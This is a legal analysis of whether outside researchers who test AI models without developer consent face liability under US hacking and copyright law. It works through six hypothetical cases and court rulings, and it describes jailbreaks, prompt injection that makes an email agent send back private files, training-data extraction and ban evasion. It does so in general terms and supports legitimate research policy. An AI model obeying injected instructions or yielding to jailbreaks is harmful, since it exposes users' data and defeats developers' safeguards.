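# Criminal liability for testing AI systems without the developer's consent

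## How outsiders test AI systems and what consent means

AI companies test their own models, and so do outsiders such as academics, journalists, security specialists, artists and curious customers. These outsiders look for security flaws, bias and dangerous behaviour, often without asking first and sometimes in breach of the company's terms of use. Whether that makes them criminals depends mostly on laws older than the technology, above all the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main US federal law against hacking, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990. Much AI testing falls somewhere between ordinary use, such as typing a question into a chatbot, and an obvious break-in, such as logging on with a stolen password.

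Third-party research means testing of an AI system by people who neither work for its developer (the company that builds the model and controls access to it) nor take the developer's money. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives the usual reason for wanting such research, which is that companies would otherwise be left to evaluate their own systems. In July 2023, many prominent AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. According to the brief, the leading companies' terms of service still prohibited independent safety research more than a year later.

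### Reaching a model

Most people use a model through a chat account. They register with the developer and accept its terms of service, a contract that includes the uses it forbids. Researchers who need thousands of answers tend to prefer the application programming interface (API), which lets a program send the questions and collect the replies. The program identifies itself with a key, a secret string much like a password. Either way, the model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the researcher sees only the model's replies.

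This gives developers unusual control over who studies their models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that a search engine needs no account and anyone can read many social media posts, whereas the prominent AI models require an account and show their answers only to the person who asked. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester sends queries and reads the outputs, from grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access, which opens the whole model. A researcher with no special arrangement gets the commercial product with its safeguards switched on, and those can hide what the model is capable of. Limits on how many requests an account may send, known as rate limits,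 can also leave too few answers for sound statistics. Some outsiders negotiate better access, but the developer decides whether to grant it, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) even the outsiders whom developers let in often get only black-box access.

The third route is to test a model without using the developer's computers. Some companies let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found outside research concentrated on OpenAI's models, because so many people used them, and on Meta's downloadable Llama models, because researchers could use them without an account that might be closed. Downloaded weights also raise fewer legal questions about access, since the computer is the researcher's own. Park and Albert (2024) write in *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*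 that work involving only one's own devices generally does not violate the CFAA. A licence still applies, however, and it can end the user's rights, as Llama 2's did if the model's outputs turned up in intellectual property litigation. Many researchers most want to know how closed models with millions of users behave, and findings about downloadable models do not settle that.

### Kinds of testing

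Red teaming, the general name for adversarial testing, means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its flaws. The term comes from computer security, where a red team plays the attacker with the target's authorisation. Longpre and colleagues note that AI researchers use it more loosely, for testers who may or may not have anyone's consent. A court therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether a test was authorised.

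Some researchers test a model without tricking it, by asking the same question many times with one detail changed (a name, a dialect, a nationality) and comparing the answers. Others use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained or told it to refuse, for instance by putting the request in a language that was rare in the training data or by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Developers collect such prompts and train the next version to resist them, and then people find new ones. One crowd-sourced effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

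In prompt injection, the tester hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This matters most for agents, which are models that can also take actions such as sending messages, opening files and buying things. According to developers' own figures, the success rate of these attacks fell across models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but it was still fairly high when the attacker got ten tries.

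Other researchers try to learn what a model was trained on and how it was built. With enough well-chosen queries, they may get it to repeat passages it memorised in training, including private details. Charnock and colleagues describe how testers can also work out a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next words, if the developer lets them see those scores.

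### Permission, silence, bans and blocks

"Without consent" covers several situations that the law may treat differently. The clearest contrast is with express permission. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a Cyber Verification Program through which security specialists can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. Its help centre, Anthropic's *Safeguards*, also lists a bug bounty for model safety, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Such permission covers only the systems and methods it names, so a tester who goes beyond them is acting without consent.

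A company is silent when neither its terms nor its staff have addressed what the researcher is doing. How much consent that silence implies depends on the setting. A company that sells an AI system's answers to the public has invited questions, including awkward ones, but its silence about an internal server doesn't imply that outsiders may test it.

Developers' terms of service also restrict testing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in late November 2026, forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization" and applies to anyone who submits inputs, even through another firm's product. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern individual accounts outside Europe, forbid users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", reverse engineer the models or extract output automatically. OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, for businesses and API customers, has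 similar rules on safeguards and reverse engineering. None of these clauses distinguishes researchers from criminals. Enforcement may do so in practice, and in 2024 Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's as often lax. But researchers cannot safely treat lax enforcement as consent, because OpenAI reserves the right to later enforce any term it previously left unenforced.

A technical block stops a request, while a rule only forbids it. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, filter what goes in and what comes out, monitor accounts and limit how many requests they can make. They can also close an account or block connections from an internet address. Rewording a request may get it past the model's refusal, but it will not reopen a closed account. It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether the model refused, a filter intervened or the user interface cut the answer short. A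 block also does not always mean that the user broke the rules. Anthropic tells users that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy.

A tester may have had authorisation, meaning legal permission to use a computer or part of it, even if the developer strongly objects to the test. Courts consider the developer's signals of permission or refusal together. Park and Albert report that some US courts have found no authorisation where a company had both banned the conduct by contract and sent a cease-and-desist letter (a written demand to stop), though the ban alone would probably not have been enough. They write that blocking an internet address may or may not count as withdrawing permission.

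### Suspension, lawsuit, prosecution

A developer that objects to a researcher's testing will usually suspend the researcher's account before any legal action begins, since suspension needs no court. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. Those figures cover all users, and the number of researchers among them is unknown. Suspension can still be serious for a researcher whose other projects run on the same account.

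A civil suit is a private claim in which the company, or someone else harmed by the testing, asks a court to award money or to order the researcher to stop. A breach of contract can be enough to justify one. OpenAI sends most disputes with individual users to a private arbitrator but keeps the right to seek a court order against unauthorised use. Park and Albert observe that firms often decide against suing researchers because lawsuits cost money and look bad, though a few may sue at a loss to deter other researchers.

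Only a criminal case can end in prison or a criminal record, and the government decides whether to bring one. In the United States, the developer can complain to the authorities but cannot bring or drop criminal charges. A company's safe harbour, a promise not to punish research that meets stated conditions, therefore cannot bind a prosecutor. The CFAA supports both private lawsuits and prosecutions, so a judge who interprets it in a dispute between two companies is also interpreting a criminal law.

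A crime normally requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. In the part of the CFAA that matters most to researchers, the act is accessing a computer without authorisation, or parts of it that one's authorisation does not cover, and obtaining information. The person must have done so "intentionally". Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumvention (bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works). Circumvention is a crime only if the person acted willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, but a lawsuit under the same section requires neither.

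Intention is also different from motive. Someone who enters a server on purpose has acted intentionally, even if they did it only to warn the owner. Good faith helps only where a statute, a prosecutor's policy or a judge gives it weight. A ban or a warning letter can count against the researcher both as a sign that permission had ended and as evidence that the researcher knew it had.

### Six test cases

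The following cases are hypothetical, though some closely resemble real events. They progress from ordinary use to access to the developer's own systems.

In Case A, a researcher sends a model several thousand job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compares the scores. The researcher uses their own account, the developer receives its fee, and no safeguard blocks the test. This is routine through an API, but using a script to do it through an ordinary ChatGPT account would fall under OpenAI's ban on automated extraction.

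In Case B, the researcher still has a valid account and writes jailbreak prompts to find out whether the model will give dangerous instructions. The terms forbid this. Some prompts work, and the researcher sees only the model's answers. The developer has not reacted.

In Case C, the developer responds by closing the account. The researcher registers again with a different email address and payment card and continues testing. Anthropic expressly forbids evading a ban this way. Account bans are familiar to people who test image generators. Longpre and colleagues report that Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who was documenting what the artist called its "visual plagiarism problem". Blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

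In Case D, an AI agent reads its user's email and can send replies. In the first version, the researcher sets up a test mailbox, puts invented private files in it and sends it a message with hidden instructions, to see whether the agent will send the files back. In the second version, the message goes to a stranger who uses the same agent, and the files that come back are real. The technique and the developer are the same in both versions, but the stranger has not agreed to the test. Even the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose would require researchers not to seek out other people's data, and to stop, report and delete if they come across any.

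In Case E, a researcher sends a model a very large number of queries designed to make it recite its training data or reveal part of its internal structure. Each query on its own might look harmless. This many queries may hit the rate limits, which both of OpenAI's contracts forbid getting round. The researcher wants to learn what the model contains, not to build a second one through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The traffic may look much the same to the developer in both cases.

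In Case F, the researcher wants to study a model that the developer has not released, and either uses a leaked key or gets into a company server. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left a key in public code on GitHub, and that the security firm GitGuardian found the key gave access to at least 60 private models. GitGuardian alerted the employee on March 2, but the key still worked on April 30, when the firm went to xAI's security team. Unlike GitGuardian, the finder in Case F keeps quiet for a while and uses the key to run experiments.

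A closer parallel to the server version came in April 2026, when members of a private online chat group reportedly reached Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used that member's access and details from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. They got in on the day Anthropic announced the model and kept using it, though not for cyberattacks.

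## Unauthorised access to an AI model under US hacking law

The group that reached Mythos by guesswork and a researcher who types a jailbreak into a chat window both obtained something from a developer's computer against the developer's wishes. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) with break-ins in mind. Whether it also covers jailbreaks depends on a few phrases that judges have disagreed about for decades. The Supreme Court settled part of that disagreement in Van Buren v. United States (2021).

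### What a prosecutor has to prove

The offence that matters most to testers is obtaining information through unauthorised access, under section 1030(a)(2)(C) of the federal criminal code. According to the official text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site, the information must come from a "protected computer", a term courts apply to practically any machine on the internet. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 paper by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar on how the statute applies to AI prompts, adds that courts also interpret "obtaining information" broadly, so looking at data on a screen is probably enough.

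Most disputes are therefore about authorisation. Someone accesses a computer "without authorization" if they have no permission to use it at all. Someone "exceeds authorized access" if they may use the computer but take or alter information in it that they are not entitled to take or alter. Most AI testers have an account, so a prosecutor would usually have to show that they exceeded their authorised access.

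Intention is easier to prove than researchers might hope. Albert and colleagues find that courts ask whether access was the person's conscious objective, and generally do not require any wish to harm or defraud. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers, but the policy does not give defendants a statutory defence.

Section 1030(a)(5) creates three damage offences. The main one covers anyone who knowingly sends a program, information, code or command and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. A tester with a valid account can commit it. The two lesser offences apply only to people who had no authorisation to access the computer. One covers reckless damage, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) thinks it could apply to companies whose own AI agents break into other firms' systems. The other does not require recklessness.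 Albert and colleagues describe it as covering damage or loss, but the text has required both since Congress amended it in 2008.

Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Courts have mostly refused to count a leak of confidential information as damage, since the data is still intact and usable. They do count congestion, and in *Pulte Homes* a federal appeals court let a company pursue a damage claim against a union whose campaign had flooded it with calls and emails. The court rejected the company's claims under the two lesser versions of the offence because the company had not adequately alleged that the union lacked authorisation to contact it.

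Obtaining information is normally a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year in prison. It becomes a felony, with up to five years, if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, or to further another crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass), or if the information was worth more than $5,000. A repeat offender faces up to ten years. Intentional damage also carries up to ten years if it leads to one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year. An academic with no commercial motive would worry mainly about the value of the information, and a jailbroken answer is hard to value. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, points out that the CFAA grades information by its value and ignores how dangerous it is.

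### Van Buren and the gates

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database for money in an FBI sting. He was authorised to use the database for police work. The Department of Justice (2020) argued that searching it for a bribe exceeded that authorisation, and a jury had agreed. The Supreme Court rejected this reading of the law by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

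According to the majority, liability depends on a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and the same is true of particular areas within it, such as files, folders or databases. Someone who is allowed to open a file does not exceed their access by opening it for a bad reason. The majority worried that the government's interpretation would criminalise people who embellish a dating profile or use a pseudonym on Facebook.

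Before 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms could be enough for a conviction, or whether the user had to get past a technical barrier. The Supreme Court resolved only part of this disagreement in *Van Buren*. In a footnote, it declined to say whether only technical barriers can limit access or whether contracts and policies can too.

Much of what developers forbid in their terms, including jailbreaking, concerns how customers use a model they are allowed to use. Such a rule resembles the police department's rule against private searches in *Van Buren*, and breaking it should not be a CFAA offence even if the Act covers contractual limits on access. The footnote in *Van Buren* that leaves open whether it does matters more for a clause that closes off part of a system, such as one reserving a certain model for approved customers. If courts decide that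 the Act covers such clauses, a developer could expose customers to prosecution just by redrafting its terms.

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers wanted to audit hiring websites for discrimination by opening accounts with invented details, which the sites' terms prohibited. They sued the government, arguing that the threat of prosecution violated their freedom of speech. In 2020, a federal trial court in Washington, D.C. held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not by itself a crime under the CFAA, and it dismissed the case as moot because the planned audits were therefore legal. No court has come closer to ruling on a bias audit of an AI model, but one trial court's decision does not bind others.

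*hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) concerned hiQ's collection of LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see without logging in. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that collecting public data is not access "without authorization". This ruling is of limited help to AI testers because most models require an account or a key. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts, however, that the trial court found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, partly for using fake profiles, and that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on the conduct.

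The same appeals court had been stricter in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures accessed Facebook through the accounts of users who had agreed to this. Facebook sent Power Ventures a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power Ventures continued from other addresses. The court said that breaching Facebook's terms would not by itself have violated the hacking law, but that Power Ventures had no authorisation once Facebook had told it to stop.

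### Is a refusal a gate?

Some years before ChatGPT, scholars were asking whether fooling a machine is hacking. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), law professor Ryan Calo and several co-authors considered attacks on a system's perception, such as altering a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads it. Calo returned to the subject on a panel, transcribed in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Is tricking a robot hacking?* (2024). One of his examples was a gambler who found that pressing a slot machine's buttons in a certain order made a win more likely. The casino called this a break-in, but the court disagreed because the gambler had not bypassed any security protocol.

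Calo would not stretch the definition of hacking to include trickery, which would make a traveller guilty of a misdemeanour for wearing make-up to confuse the government's facial recognition at an airport. Calo still wanted an express exception for researchers. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, replied that no exception is needed if tricking a computer falls outside the statute, and that other laws can deal with someone who causes a pile-up.

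Albert and colleagues apply the question to language models. A typical application filters inputs and outputs, and adds its own hidden instructions (the system prompt) to the user's text. Albert and colleagues call a jailbreak "direct prompt injection", and use "indirect prompt injection" for instructions hidden in material that the model reads. They conclude that a prompt from someone with no right to use the model at all would almost surely be an offence if it retrieved information. For someone with an account, they find that *Van Buren* can be read in two ways.

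If exceeding access means entering a closed part of the computer, a jailbreak does not qualify, since the user types into the same box as always. Albert and colleagues compare it to a thief tricking someone behind a closed door into revealing a secret. But the Court also wrote of obtaining information located in areas that are "off limits". On that wording, how the user got the information might not matter, so long as it came from a forbidden area. A court could even treat a simple safety filter as enough to put information off limits. Albert and colleagues think this reading supports a reasonable but not definitive case for liability.

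Kilovaty is more confident that a jailbreak is a crime. The first premise of the argument is that the test under *Van Buren* is whether code stops a user from performing an action or reaching data. But the Court wrote about reaching computers and areas within them. Kilovaty added the part about actions, and the argument depends on it because someone jailbreaking a model has already reached the model.

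Kilovaty then treats a model's content restrictions as code of this kind, calling them "hard-coded". That may fairly describe a separate filter, but a model's own refusals are tendencies acquired in training, and rewording a request can change whether the model refuses. More importantly, a password check depends on who is asking, whereas a refusal usually depends on what they ask for. Kilovaty sees part of the difficulty and cites the view of Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, that bypassing code is criminal only if the code is a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump". Because it is hard to say which a safeguard is, Kilovaty suggests that the law may need a new approach to authorisation, based more on the user's state of mind and the content generated. That seems right about what it would take for the law to cover bypassing these safeguards, but it is an argument for changing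 the law.

SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form to get records that the form should not return. Kerr considers this "unauthorized and illegal", and Kilovaty says the same should go for jailbreaks because both make a system do something that code normally prevents. But Kerr's reasons, as quoted in the *Cornell Policy Review* article *Ignore Prior Instructions*, concern the proper means of access to "information on the server". SQL injection retrieves a record that was already there, whereas a jailbroken model that writes instructions for a bomb produces text that was not stored on the computer beforehand. The comparison works better if the model can search a company's files and the prompt makes it return a customer's record.

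The remaining premises are that generated text counts as information and that engineering a prompt is intentional. A court would probably accept both for the purposes of "obtains information", since that phrase requires so little. But they are not enough to support the argument, because deliberately writing a prompt amounts to intentionally exceeding one's permission only if the refusal set the limit of that permission.

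Under present law, a user with a valid account who gets around an ordinary refusal probably does not gain unauthorised access. The system prompt and memorised training data are harder cases, because they existed before the user asked and the developer meant to keep them private. If a model is just a powerful database with no separate areas, *Van Buren* seems to narrow liability, since a user who may enter the only area has no other area to enter without authorisation. Albert and colleagues suggest instead that liability would widen.

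Developers could also make refusals more like access controls by lifting them for users who prove their identity. Anthropic already adjusts some safeguards for security specialists who pass its verification programme. A prosecutor could argue that an unverified user who jailbreaks past such a refusal has entered a service reserved for others. No court appears to have considered this argument.

### Hidden instructions and attacks that do damage

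Albert and colleagues' conclusions differ according to how the prompt reaches the model and whether it does anything beyond getting information out.

| Type of prompt | Obtaining information, (a)(2)(C) | Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that only retrieves information | Almost certain liability without any authorisation; unclear with an account | Unlikely, as a leak is not damage |
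| Hidden instructions that only retrieve information | Less likely, as the deceived user does the accessing | Unlikely, as a leak is not damage |
| Jailbreak that degrades or disrupts the system | Possible but unclear, and only if information comes out | Likely if it disrupts the service for others |
| Hidden instructions that degrade or disrupt the system | Unclear who accessed the system and with what intention | Unclear who sent the command and with what intention |

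Hidden instructions are difficult to prosecute because an innocent person triggers them, for instance by asking an assistant to summarise a web page. According to *Ignore Prior Instructions*, under a strict reading of *Van Buren* the attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their access. Albert and colleagues suggest that a court could treat the innocent party as a conduit through which the attacker gains access, at least where the attacker plants instructions in data that a model will later train on. They call this theory novel and are not sure a court would accept it. It seems more promising where the attacker is after a particular person's files, because the intention is then clear even though the means are indirect.

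The effect on other people is likely to matter most in deciding whether there was damage. A jailbreak that changes only one conversation doesn't affect the service for anyone else. But researchers have also demonstrated prompts that corrupt an assistant's stored memory, so that it keeps failing in later sessions, and ways to poison the public datasets that developers use to train models. Either could impair a system that other people use. It may still be hard to prove that the prompt was the cause, since models also develop odd behaviour without being attacked.

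A defendant could argue that the Constitution protects a jailbreak as free speech, since it may be only a paragraph of English. In 2008, Boston's transit authority tried to use the CFAA's damage provision against students who planned a conference talk about how to ride the subway for free. The judge doubted that giving a talk was a "transmission" under the statute, noting that the words next to "information" were technical ones like "code" and "command". The case settled without a written opinion on the point. Albert and colleagues think a damage charge based on a plain-language prompt might fail on constitutional grounds, but they acknowledge that courts have rarely accepted such challenges to the CFAA. A judge might also see a prompt written to produce a predictable result as more like code than speech.

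### What courts have had to decide so far

Developers have sometimes called prompting "hacking" without suing over it. In February 2024, OpenAI moved to dismiss a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, telling the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The newspaper had used the prompts to collect evidence that the model could reproduce its articles. Because OpenAI made the accusation only in seeking to have the copyright suit dismissed, the judge did not have to decide whether the prompts violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

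In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of people in a federal court in Virginia, with claims that included violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It alleged that they had stolen API keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service and used them, with purpose-built software, to create images that the service's safeguards should have stopped. Using a customer's stolen key is access without authorisation on any reading of the Act, so a judge could rule for Microsoft without deciding whether defeating an image filter is hacking.

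*Amazon v. Perplexity* has produced the first federal appeals court decision on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not allow this, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026, the trial court temporarily barred the assistant from the site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that the judge found such access may be illegal even if the user has given the assistant permission.

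The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on August 4, 2026, but did not decide whose permission counts. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the central sentence: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". The user was the one with access, as EFF had argued in a brief. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals.

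On September 10 the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing. Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes the complaint as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. The case is back before the trial court, according to the late-November timeline in Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026), and there is no final judgment.

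The court's caution about criminalising everyday use would help someone accused of jailbreaking. But a researcher who runs a script or an agent is its user, and therefore the person who accesses the developer's computers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Perplexity's users. The decision also depends on how the product works, and Ropes & Gray warn that a court may reach a different result for an agent that contacts another company's servers directly. An evaluation service that queries models from its own machines would be in that position.

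There appears to be no public record of a prosecutor charging a researcher for testing an AI model. This is only weak evidence that such testing is legal, since prosecutors have wide discretion and may have had other priorities. Albert and colleagues note that federal and state prosecutors have pursued good-faith security researchers in the past.

States have their own hacking laws, and the Justice Department's policy does not bind state prosecutors. Albert and colleagues describe California's law as very similar to the CFAA, while McCarthy considers it broader. The wording supports McCarthy, because the law covers people who knowingly access a computer and take or use data without permission, even if they had permission to access the computer. In the Amazon case, the Ninth Circuit said that the California inquiry focuses on "the person accessing or causing the access". That could matter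 to someone who causes another person's agent to access a computer.

### The six cases under the CFAA

The hiring audit in Case A is very unlikely to be a crime. The researcher has an account, no barrier blocks access to the model and, as in *Sandvig*, the audit aims to detect discrimination. OpenAI's ban on automated extraction should not change that, because it restricts how customers use a service that is open to them.

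Case B, the jailbreak from a valid account, is probably legal under the CFAA too, for the same reasons that weigh against Kilovaty's argument. The risk is greater than in Case A because no court has ruled on it and a court could still adopt Albert and colleagues' broader reading. The risk would increase if the prompt extracted the system prompt or if the developer offered the same answers only to verified users.

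In Case C, the developer has closed the researcher's account and the researcher has returned using another email address. Criminal liability now becomes a serious possibility. The researcher can argue that the gate is open because the developer lets anybody register, and that *Sandvig* also involved invented account details. But the plaintiffs in *Sandvig* had not been banned. *Power Ventures* suggests that someone who has been personally refused access and hides their identity to get round the refusal has no authorisation. Much would depend on the notice. "We have suspended this account" is less clear than "you may no longer use our services", and a lawyer's letter would leave little doubt. If permission has ended, prosecutors could also charge the lesser damage offences.

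Liability in Case D depends on whose data the researcher attacks. If they use a test mailbox and invented files, they attack only their own data, and the position is much like Case B. If they send the hidden message to a stranger and receive real files, they have intentionally obtained information from a mailbox they had no right to open. Their defence would be that the stranger's agent did the accessing. But if an agent is only a tool, the researcher was arguably the one using it, because they wrote the instructions it followed. The Ninth Circuit did not have to consider a hijacked agent, so the question is open, but it would be reckless to rely on this defence.

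For Case E, the large-scale extraction of training data or internal structure, the outcome depends on whether that material counts as a separate area of the computer. A rate limit restricts how much a user may request, which is closer to slowing access than blocking it, although opening extra accounts to avoid the limit would bring the researcher nearer to Case C. Extraction is not damage if the service keeps running normally, but sending so many requests that other customers cannot use the service could be, if the researcher intended this. If a court found that the researcher had exceeded authorised access, details of a commercial model's design might well be worth more than $5,000, which would make the offence a felony.

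Case F is a crime on any of these readings. A key or a server login is the sort of gate the Supreme Court described, and an employee who leaves a key in public code has not given permission to everyone who finds it. Reporting the key without trying it involves no access to the developer's systems, but running experiments with it does, however useful the results. Value could again make the offence a felony. The researcher might also face the separate fraud offence, which requires an intent to defraud (U.S. Code, 2008). Under that provision, computing time counts as something of value once the researcher has used more than $5,000 worth in a year.

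## Bypassing a model's safeguards under US copyright law

A tester who is not liable under the CFAA may still have to consider copyright law. Section 1201 bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Congress passed it in 1998 because digital technology had made it easy to make and share near-perfect copies of films and music. But computer programs are copyrighted works too, so the ban also applies to locks on the software in a tractor or a phone, and possibly to locks on the software around an AI model. A person can violate the ban without copying anything, although federal appeals courts disagree about whether the bypassing must be linked to copyright infringement.

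An AI system includes software besides the model, such as the chat window, the filters and the code that counts each customer's requests. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter thought copyright likely protects at least some of these programs. Whether it protects the model itself is unsettled. It is also unclear whether someone who sends questions over the internet gains access to the model, since another program may pass the messages back and forth.

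Much depends on two definitions. To circumvent a measure is to decrypt a work or otherwise "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" only if it ordinarily requires people to apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password fits the second definition well because the user must supply it to get in.

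### When circumvention is a crime

Section 1204 punishes willful circumvention for commercial advantage or private financial gain with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000 for a first offence. Both maximums double for later offences.

The financial gain requirement protects most academics. Section 1204 also exempts nonprofit educational institutions, though it does not mention the people who work there. Independent testers are less safe, because copyright law defines financial gain to include even the expectation of receiving anything of value. This could include a consultant who bypasses a safeguard to impress clients, or someone hoping for a bounty.

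Willfulness can be hard to prove. In 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he gave a talk on e-book security at a conference in Las Vegas. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed the restrictions from Adobe's e-books, and prosecutors charged the company under a separate part of Section 1201 that bans trafficking in circumvention tools. The jury acquitted ElcomSoft in 2002, after the judge told jurors they could convict only if the company had known its conduct was illegal.

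In a civil case, a successful claimant can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving its losses. If a court treated every prompt as a separate act, an automated run of 10,000 jailbreak prompts would cost a researcher at least $2 million. The judge could reduce that sum if the researcher had no reason to know the conduct was illegal.

### The exemption for security research

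The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) lists the permanent exemptions that Congress wrote into Section 1201, including one for security testing. That exemption applies only if the computer's owner or operator has authorised the testing and the testing breaks no other law, so it does not protect people who test without consent.

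Congress also set up a procedure for temporary exemptions. Every three years, people petition the Copyright Office, the Register takes evidence and makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress decides. Petitioners have to show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years.

One of these temporary exemptions covers good-faith security research, meaning a search for a "security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's messages has found one. It is much less clear that a model's lower scores for applicants with foreign names count as one, since nobody has broken into anything and the system is running normally. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, argued that the exemption might not cover important tests such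 as manipulating a model into racial discrimination or into producing synthetic child abuse material.

The exemption also requires researchers either to have lawfully acquired the device or to have authorisation from the system's owner or operator. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a laptop can meet that condition, but someone who tests a model on the developer's servers against the developer's wishes cannot. Most tests of commercial chatbots without the developer's consent would therefore fall outside the exemption even if bias counted as a security flaw.

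### A petition for AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office for a new exemption that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". The Office called the proposal Class 4. Weiss did not suggest wording for the rule or take part in the hearing, and others made most of the argument.

The Hacking Policy Council, the bug bounty company HackerOne and the group OpenPolicy filed comments in favour of the exemption. They wanted to extend it to research on other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery, and the council and OpenPolicy also wanted it to cover AI that is not generative. A group of academics joined them, several of whom co-wrote *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. In a joint letter with the academics, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) listed barriers to research, including blocked prompts,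 rate limits and restricted outputs, and said these were "not theoretical". The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of research into AI safety.

No AI developer filed an objection in its own name. The opponents were ACT (a trade association for app makers), the two bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of entertainment groups called Joint Creators II. They worried that the exemption would cover too much. Manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players, and a lawyer for Joint Creators II said at the hearing that the proposed wording would reach "any computer under the sun". The opponents also called the exemption premature because governments were still working out how to regulate AI.

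The opponents' more effective argument was that the petitioners had not identified any technical access control they needed to bypass. The opponents said the terms of service were what stopped the researchers, and the Copyright Office has no power to release anyone from a contract.

### Why the Register refused

Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024. The Librarian of Congress then adopted regulations based on her recommendations, and the regulations took effect on October 28, according to the text on govinfo.

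The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, accepted much of what the researchers had said. She described their work as socially important and concluded that, even if it did involve copying protected code, all four factors that courts weigh in deciding whether a use is fair would favour the researchers. She considered only models that customers reach over the internet, because nobody had given an example of Section 1201 hindering research on a model that researchers ran themselves. She found that none of the methods researchers had described using on those online models was likely to be circumvention.

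The first was opening another account after a ban. Perlmutter agreed that a login system is a classic example of an access control and that hacking into one could violate Section 1201. But a banned researcher who registers again, or borrows a colleague's account, gives the system valid credentials. Most federal trial courts have held that this is not circumvention, even if the person had no right to use the credentials, because the login system worked as intended. Perlmutter added in a footnote that she was not approving the conduct.

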